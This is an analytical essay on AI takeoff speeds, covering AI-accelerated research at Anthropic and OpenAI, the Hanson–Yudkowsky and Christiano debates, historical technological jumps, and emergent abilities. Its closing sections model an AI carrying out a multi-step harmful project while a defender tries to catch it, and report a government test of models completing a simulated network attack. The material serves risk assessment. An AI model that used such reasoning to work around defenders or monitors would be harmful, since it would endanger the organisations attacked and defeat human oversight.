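Effective compute grows partly through more training compute and partly through better software. Suppose software accounted for a share f of past growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole increase, so doubling the overall growth rate requires software to improve 1 + 1/f times as fast as before. That is 2.5 times as fast if f is two-thirds, and 3 times if f is one-half. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

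Researchers also need experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally and combine in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same chips, improving software twice as fast takes four times the labour, and improving it three times as fast takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising even if the pace stays the same. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates that around ten times the labour is needed today. She means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would have to coordinate.

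Ten is close to the twelve in the polls, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the match is only modest support, because the ten was calculated from METR's doubling and an assumed formula rather than measured, and the twelve comes from a Slack poll.

### Doubts about the doubling

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but defended the removal on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's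 research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Seeing all the evidence might not have settled the question either. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening published by uncutnews.ch, includes METR's admission that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together, and METR's own team disagreed.

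The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. According to Scripps News, METR warns that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Much of research is messy in this way, since someone has to decide which problem is worth solving before anyone can grade a solution. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily for its own internal tests than for outside ones.

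The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic was behind its rivals until 2025 and then caught up, its pace would have risen even if the field's had not, and Naam thinks that much of the acceleration in the public record came from catching up. METR named the slow baseline as one reason its estimate might be too high. But it also said the estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated how much new models could do in the real world.

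In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research at the time.

METR and Anthropic's staff agreed that people still ran the research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only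 35 percent at launching them.

Naam calculates from such figures that, at an 80 percent success rate, AI could handle real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap is good evidence against using benchmark time horizons to forecast when AI can do research alone. It is weaker evidence against METR's doubling, because AI can speed up a researcher a great deal by doing many short tasks well.

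### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A separate sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which METR's assessment did not cover. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next, averaged over all the fragments.

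GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of 37 and 40 percent, respectively. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It then fell steeply, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 percent.

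The curve's turn from nearly flat to steep is hardly comparable to the doubling at Anthropic, though it looks more dramatic. The earlier fall was so slow that even a moderate improvement would look large beside it. OpenAI's models also became much more capable during those years because the company taught them to reason at length before answering, which does not show up in pretraining loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for it. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of unseen text is small.

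The loss data are better evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only "in a smaller part" to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki expects AI's part to grow, perhaps abruptly. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

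### Choosing experiments

A shortage of computing power for experiments is the most serious obstacle to a software explosion, and a researcher who chooses experiments well needs less computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments, using eight open-ended research tasks such as selecting data for pretraining. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had a single chip and 40 hours of computing time. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the researchers used the best human attempt as the standard.

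If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needs 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months). Another year of growth at the recent rate would raise the multiplier about fivefold at the slow end of that interval and more than a hundredfold at the fast end.

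However, models' improvement did not accelerate when measured by their final scores, and the doubling time stayed at 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because research often slows down towards the end. Suppose an expert's score climbs quickly for 20 hours and then hardly moves for another 20. A model that was only slightly better throughout might match the expert's final score in half the time, giving it a multiplier of 2. So the rapid doubling may partly reflect models reaching expert results sooner without getting much beyond them.

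Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The probability that better research judgement alone would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They described the substitution as naive. Their tasks have quick feedback, clear scores and problems that somebody else has already chosen.

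AI looks weaker where those conditions don't hold. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77 percent. In July, METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made about 33 times faster. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped it up by only about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Stronger models have appeared since, but the test is still relevant because much of a leading laboratory's work is improving software that is already well optimised.

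### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra thinks a naive reading of METR's findings points to superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. She infers from the doubling of overall progress that AI has multiplied researchers' labour by about ten, and she expects that multiplier to grow as the models improve. The extra labour would produce better models sooner, and those would multiply labour again, so each round of improvement would take less time than the last.

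The inference from past to present labour depends on the formula above, but the one-year conclusion depends mainly on compounding. Each improvement in the models must add enough labour to raise the pace again, despite scarcer ideas and limited experiments. If it adds only enough to offset these constraints, progress continues at twice the old rate.

A simple calculation, cruder than a full forecasting model, shows how much depends on this. It assumes that AI progress now runs at twice the old pace, and that the pace doubles again each time AI advances by a fixed amount, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

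| Progress that doubles the pace again | Progress after 6 months | Progress after 12 months | Diverges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None does: the pace stays at twofold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | Never |
| 4 years' worth | 1.1 years | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 years' worth | 1.2 years | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 year's worth | 1.7 years | – | 9 months |

If we read the past year as one in which the pace doubled over two years' worth of progress, the two-year row is the natural extrapolation. It gives 3.4 years' worth of progress in the next twelve months. Whether that is enough for superintelligence depends on how far away superintelligence is, which METR did not measure. If it is more than 3.4 years' worth of progress away, reaching it within a year would require AI research to speed up faster than this. In practice, the time that training runs take would also slow the later rounds of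 improvement.

METR's evidence gives some support to compounding. Its researchers saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute over the next twelve months. But they changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as they got more detailed information, and they were not confident in the result. If AI labour did cause most of the doubling, that is also evidence against Whitfill and Wu's most pessimistic estimate, in which extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. This evidence is weaker if Anthropic was also increasing its computing power for experiments.

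### Whether the feedback exceeds its threshold

The 1.9 figure compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since. It could reflect either a single lasting speedup or a pace that is still rising, and only the second would mean that the acceleration is compounding. METR says some growth rates have recently risen further, which favours the second explanation, but a few months of data can't separate the two well, as the similar six-month figures in most rows of the table suggest.

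Comparing AI research to Fermi's pile gives a rough way to interpret the size of the speedup. If each improvement leads to k further improvements, and k is below 1, feedback multiplies people's progress by 1/(1 − k). If AI has multiplied Anthropic's progress by 1.7, k is about 0.4, and if by 3, k is about 0.67. Both values are well below the threshold of 1. However, the formula applies only once each improvement has had its full effect, and a generation of models takes months. A loop with k above 1 could look much the same in its first few rounds.

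The evidence on autonomy is easier to interpret. In October 2026, neither Anthropic's models nor OpenAI's could run AI research without people, so the loop was still below its threshold in the strict sense that progress depended on people. But progress could start to accelerate before people became unnecessary if AI multiplied their work by increasing amounts. The published data don't show whether this is happening.

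They also don't yield a reliable value for r, the returns to research, because estimating r requires separate measurements of software quality and research effort. Cotra's tenfold figure for labour can't serve as the measurement of effort, because she derived it from the pace of progress. A better test would follow several generations of models while recording staff, spending and experimental compute. If the pace of progress kept rising while those inputs grew no faster than before, compounding would be the most likely explanation.

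## Jumps in ability that need no self-improvement

An AI could become much more capable in a short time without improving itself. Researchers might find the one key idea that had been missing. A company might suddenly spend far more on chips, or start tens of thousands of copies of a new system on the day it finishes training. Progress might also be steady and only look sudden, because people tend to judge AI by comparing it with themselves.

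### A last missing component

The case for a missing component rests mainly on human evolution. In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about sudden AI progress, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share 95 percent of their DNA and have brains with much the same anatomy, yet humans are vastly more capable. This suggested to him that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added", though he called the evidence only a light suggestion. The two lineages separated millions of years ago, so the difference may come from many accumulated changes rather than one missing component.

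A toy calculation shows how much one component could matter. Suppose a project needs five abilities, and an AI's chance of success is the product of its chances of getting each one right. An AI that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.05 on the fifth, say long-term memory, succeeds 3 percent of the time. If its memory rises to 0.9, it succeeds 59 percent of the time, although the other four abilities haven't changed. But this is a jump only if memory improves all at once. If memory improved by 0.05 a year, the success rate would rise by about three percentage points a year for 17 years.

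The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects AI ability to jump all at once. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that the human cortex proves such a core exists. The cortex repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times, the genome that specifies the brain is small, and this one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes expects that once somebody finds an equivalent algorithm, training and running a human-level AI will take roughly one consumer gaming chip. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take between 0 and 30 person-years of work.

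One objection is that somebody should have found such a valuable algorithm by now, given the billions of dollars people have spent looking. Byrnes replies that an idea can be simple in hindsight and still very hard to discover. His example is how to infer causes from data, which confused researchers for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Another objection is that AI might do much of the searching, so the missing component would arrive as one more product of AI-assisted research rather than from a small team that nobody was watching. Byrnes doubts this, because he expects language models to be only a helpful tool in the search, as earlier research software was.

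Hanson instead thought humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate insights through culture, using language to pass them on precisely. Culture brings little benefit until there is enough to support it, so it could produce a threshold without any new brain architecture. If he was right, AI may not make a comparable leap, because language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start. Even *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says language and science may not act as thresholds for AI for this reason. It also acknowledges that nobody knows which change mattered in humans, or therefore how far AI is from a similar threshold.

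The human leap was also quick only by the standards of evolution. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that chimpanzee-like ancestors took about seven million years to evolve into modern humans, out of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which he dates from 1955, is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, but it shows that even a long series of intermediate stages can pass too quickly to give much warning.

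### A sudden increase in spending

Companies can buy more computing power, and models trained with more of it are usually more capable. If AI companies normally increased their training compute fourfold each year, a company that increased it a hundredfold in one step would get about 3.3 years of growth at once. A promising result might prompt a company to do this. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) debate, Yudkowsky imagines a company's board seeing a system's performance and deciding to spend $100 million on a larger version.

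The size of the jump depends on how much extra computing power improves an AI. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that ten thousand times as much computing power might make a mediocre AI only ten times as effective at improving things. Even that poor return would be a very large change if it came within a month.

This route works best when the starting budget is small. A thousandfold increase from $100,000 brings the cost to $100 million, which a rich company could raise quickly. The same increase from $1 billion brings it to a trillion dollars, and nobody could make the chips quickly enough. The leading laboratories have already used up much of the room for such increases that existed in 2008. Spending on a neglected approach to AI could still grow hugely, although Byrnes's approach would hardly need that growth.

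Past increases in the size of AI models did not produce anything like the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans. A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The website page gives GPT-2 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-3 175 billion, and GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is a thousandfold increase in four years, while human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Parameters aren't neurons, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against the idea that a modest increase in size will by itself transform what an AI can do.

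### Many copies at once

It takes much more computation to train a model than to run one copy of it. For each fragment of text, training a typical language model takes about three times as many operations as running it. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion fragments in 90 days. The same chips could then process 30 trillion fragments in the next 90 days. One copy working without a break at 50 fragments a second gets through about 390 million in that time, so the company could run about 77,000 copies. In practice it could run fewer, because chips are less efficient at running models than at training them. But it would gain a large workforce as soon as training ended, whereas a country needs decades to raise and educate one.

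Yudkowsky drew a similar contrast with evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over five million years, while an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. It might also use spare hardware to think faster instead of making more copies of itself. Chips at the time already ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second.

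The main weakness of this route, which he also identified, is that copies add little if a single system can't do the important part of the job. Four chimpanzees don't equal one human, and ten novice programmers can't replace one with ten years' experience. Copies also share the original system's blind spots. But for work that people can divide into independent tasks, such as checking many programs for errors, the gain could be close to proportional to the number of copies.

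A large jump also requires spare hardware. If earlier models already occupy the chips, the new model mostly replaces old copies instead of adding to them, and the total gain is only the difference between the models. The biggest jump would therefore come from the first system good enough to put idle chips to use, or from a design that needed far fewer chips. If Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, the world already has enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

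### A scale that covers only people

Yudkowsky has argued that people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, although they are close together compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI could improve for decades below the narrow human range while everyone called it stupid, then pass through that range in a few months.

Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It reaches 24 after five years, which is lower than almost any person, then 73 after six years and 219 after seven. The growth rate never changes, but anyone comparing the AI with people would notice little for five years and then see it overtake everyone in the next two. The numbers are only illustrative, because IQ ranks people against one another and nobody has defined what it means to triple it.

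In this case the jump in ability is an illusion, but its effects may be real. An employer choosing between an AI and a person cares about which is better at the job, not how gradually the AI improved. However, AI overtakes people suddenly only if its abilities all rise together, and so far they have not. Computers beat the best human chess players in the 1990s and the best Go players in 2016, and they still do badly at some tasks that people find easy. This unevenness spreads the change over decades and gives people more chances to notice it.

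### Jumps in earlier technologies

History offers some evidence of how often technologies jump. AI Impacts (2015), a research group, began collecting cases to judge whether AI was likely to do the same. Its researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then measured a jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to get as far. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that they examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead, affecting twelve trends in all.

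The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and offered a bounty for suggestions. Because these trends were not typical, the researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the old trend | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and huge investment |
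| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Warmest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Elo rating | None above 10 | – |

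Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Grace (2015) explains that a weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy just over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. Several of the routes combined here. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, the bomb needed a critical mass of material, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But explosive power per dollar did not clearly jump, so even here, whether there was a jump depends on the measure.

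Transatlantic flight shows how years of steady progress can take effect all at once when a missing component is supplied. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft couldn't compete until they could fly some 1,600 miles, which they could by 1919. The first to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as a liner. Anyone following aircraft speeds and ranges separately could have seen this coming. The equivalent for AI would be to track abilities that are still too weak or unreliable to use, as well as the tasks it already does.

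The *Great Eastern* shows that an investment can produce a jump without bringing much benefit. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The estimate that it was 400 years ahead of the trend depends on how one extends the trend. British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if ships in general followed the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. However, that curve predicted infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, and nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

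Grace found about one large jump per trend every thousand years, which gives a 3 percent chance of a large jump in a given trend over thirty years. But large jumps made up about 14 percent of the progress in the trends. The second figure is more relevant to AI if AI still has a long way to go and is progressing much faster than most technologies. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, contained a substantial jump, which is mildly reassuring.

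Even the doubling in speed that METR measured at Anthropic would not count as a discontinuity in the survey. A year at double speed puts the company about one year ahead of its old trend, and the survey counted only jumps of at least ten years. But in 14 of the 15 trends that changed speed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking.

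### Abilities that appear abruptly in language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a series of them that differ mainly in size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger ones had it, and it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply for versions trained with more.

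Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰, which rises from 0.1 to 11 percent as p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, and then to 60 percent as p reaches 0.95. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers therefore turns steady improvement into a jump in the score.

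When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was, the improvement looked much smoother. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also produced similar "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score.

This is good evidence that the models' underlying abilities usually improve gradually, but not that their usefulness does. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program that is 95 percent correct may not run. For such work, the strict score is the one that matters. A smoother score might still let people anticipate the jump.

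Later research only partly supports this. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI says it predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. However, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when they used smoother scores. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training small models on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict when it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Companies can increase computing power by that much in about a year, so this gives little warning.

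### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson did not deny that AI would transform the world.

Hanson's main argument drew on research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations that help with a wide range of tasks are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence applies to practically every mental task, so he expected progress in it to depend on a vast amount of knowledge and computing power, which many developers and users would build up together. One team might find a clever new architecture, but he thought this would account for only a small part of the progress.

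Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate video conferencing, email and linked text. Hanson reasoned that if a few key insights were enough for a small team to race ahead, Engelbart's team should have done so. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that such tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

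He added that, among dozens of changes over the past few million years, only three had greatly and lastingly sped up growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each had spread its gains more evenly than the one before, because useful knowledge leaked out faster. This pattern makes a sudden lead for one AI project less likely, though three events are weak evidence for a forecast.

Yudkowsky objected to relying only on ideas that had already worked on familiar cases. He asked how anyone could have used this method to predict the effects of human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. So Hanson's method is safest when the future resembles the past, and they disagreed partly about whether it will.

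Events since then support parts of both views. Hanson was right that capable AI would need enormous amounts of knowledge and computing power, and Yudkowsky's guess that a mind roughly comparable to a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer looks less plausible now. But a general method of learning worked, and the same basic design now translates, programs and does mathematics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson had expected simulated human brains to arrive before hand-built AI, and he admired Cyc, a project to give computers knowledge by entering it piece by piece.

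### Christiano's slightly less powerful AI

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the case for gradual progress without relying on a detailed theory of innovation. *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, somebody will probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would still be extraordinarily useful, so it would already be transforming the economy when its successor arrived. Christiano concluded that the most powerful AI would emerge in a world that had already changed dramatically.

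As a test, he predicted that world output will double within some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing about 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The test is only meaningful if the four-year period ends before the one-year period starts, because an economy that grows for four years and doubles in the last has also at least doubled over all four.

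Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution had not selected for skill at science or technology, so chimpanzees might have been a few simple changes away from being much better at both. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they are likely to make such changes as soon as they can. Alexander compares evolution to a company that improves its products for years before it remembers to set up a sales department. Sales then soar overnight, but few companies would miss such an easy gain for so long. Christiano did not regard this argument as conclusive, and according to Alexander he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

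Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before a powerful one, but denied that its effect must be only slightly smaller. He argued that a precursor may contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights and achieve almost nothing. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers did not have an earlier machine that flew 80 percent slower. He also argued that no one had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

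Yudkowsky's example from AI was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He thought it contained little new technology but broke the trend in how well computers played. In a further published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. The disagreement is hard to settle from memorable cases, because people forget the inventions that improved a little each year. AI Impacts went looking for jumps, yet found no large, clear one in 26 of the 38 trends it studied.

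Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a test, because regulators and other institutions can keep a useful AI out of the economy for years. Designing a vaccine in an hour rather than a day makes little difference if approval takes months. In the scenario he considered most likely, world output keeps growing at about 5 percent a year until a superintelligence suddenly ends human history. Output figures would then give no warning, however smoothly the underlying technology improved.

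This may be true, but it makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test before it is too late. Christiano's view requires weaker systems to become very valuable first, while Yudkowsky's allows this but doesn't require it. Language models have become widely useful since 2021, though they have not yet caused the economic acceleration that Christiano predicted. Their usefulness is some evidence for his view, but it doesn't rule out a later jump from a different kind of AI.

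### Gradual progress on a short calendar

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI would have large effects sooner, because weaker systems would matter. People often hear the term as a prediction that there is plenty of time. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that smooth progress might even take less time overall than progress with a jump in it. If useful AI arrives early, it can attract money and speed up research for years before the most powerful systems appear.

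In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander points out that smooth growth can also be dangerously fast. He describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Within another year, AI in the model is far beyond human ability.

Even gradual progress can fail Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose AI produces 0.1 percent of world output and everything else grows by 3 percent a year. If AI's output triples every year, the first four-year doubling of world output ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the test is just met. If AI's output quadruples every year, growth is still continuous, but the one-year doubling begins about four months before the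 four-year doubling ends, so the test fails.

In the second case, world output would grow by about 5 percent in one year, then by 12, 36 and 100 percent in the next three. A government that waited for the 12 percent year before acting would have two years until the economy was 2.7 times as large.

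## How danger can rise faster than ability

AI could improve steadily every year and still become dangerous quite suddenly. An attacker usually has to get many steps right in a row, so a small improvement at each step can turn a hopeless plan into one that often works.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a harmful project has 20 necessary steps, and an AI has the same chance, p, of getting each one right. Suppose also that the steps are independent, the AI gets one try at each, and nobody is trying to stop it. The chance that the whole project succeeds is then p²⁰. If p is 70 percent, the project succeeds 0.08 percent of the time, or about once in 1,250 attempts. The success rate rises to 12 percent when p is 90 percent, 36 percent when p is 95 percent, and 67 percent when p is 98 percent.

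Tests of single steps would show the AI going from fairly reliable to very reliable, while the number of projects it finished would jump from almost none to a great many. In the same way, all-or-nothing scoring made language models' arithmetic seem to improve abruptly.

None of the three assumptions is realistic, and the curve looks very different without them. In this table, an AI that gets caught has to abandon the project.

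| Success per step | One try, no defender | One retry per step, no defender | One try, 5% risk of capture at each step | Unlimited retries, 5% risk of capture on each try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 15% | 0.03% | 23% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 13% | 34% |
| 98% | 67% | 99% | 24% | 35% |

A single retry helps a weaker AI greatly, so an AI can become dangerous while it still looks unreliable. Attackers can also repeat the whole project. If the chance of success against each target is 0.08 percent, an attacker who tries a thousand targets has a 55 percent chance of succeeding against at least one.

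A defender with a 5 percent chance of catching the AI at each step cuts the AI's success rate by nearly two-thirds. If the AI can retry without limit but risks capture every time, the steep rise almost disappears. A persistent AI eventually gets through every step unless the defender catches it first, so the outcome depends mainly on how watchful the defender is. With a 20 percent risk of capture on every try, even the 98 percent AI would succeed only about 1 percent of the time.

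Real steps aren't independent either. Suppose half of all targets are poorly protected, and the AI gets 95 percent of the steps right against those but only 45 percent against the rest. Its average is 70 percent, yet with one try per step and no defender it completes all twenty steps against 18 percent of targets. If every step independently had a 70 percent chance, it would succeed against only 0.08 percent. The danger therefore starts earlier and rises less steeply than with independent steps. But if the AI is stuck at 5 percent on one step, the project can't succeed more than 5 percent of the time, however good the AI becomes at the other nineteen.

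### Fixed defences, falling costs and wider access

A defence that never changes may hold for years and then fail once AI is good enough to get past it. Many organisations run the same software and make the same mistakes, so one improvement in AI can expose thousands of them, whereas different defences would fail one at a time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge this problem, although they expect AI's dangers to grow gradually. They give the example of the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

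Falling costs can have a similar effect. Suppose a criminal uses AI to attempt break-ins, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds and earns $1,000, so that an attempt is worth $10 on average. The criminal loses money if each attempt costs $12, but if the cost falls to $8, every similar target becomes worth attacking, even though the AI is no better at breaking in than before.

Danger also grows as more people get access to the same ability. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that with AI, one motivated person might do what previously took a team of experts and a lot of money. A company can refuse service to such a person only if the model runs on the company's own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision.

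In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

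If that gap persists, an ability that a leading company develops in April will be available to almost anyone between August and November.

### What AI could do by the spring of 2026

AI doesn't need to be generally intelligent to be dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. For example, they thought a narrow AI might be superhuman at finding security flaws long before any AI could improve itself.

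AISI has built a test much like the 20-step project, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Yet the two were about equal on isolated apprentice-level tasks, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*. A difference in ability that barely shows on short tasks can determine whether an AI completes a long one.

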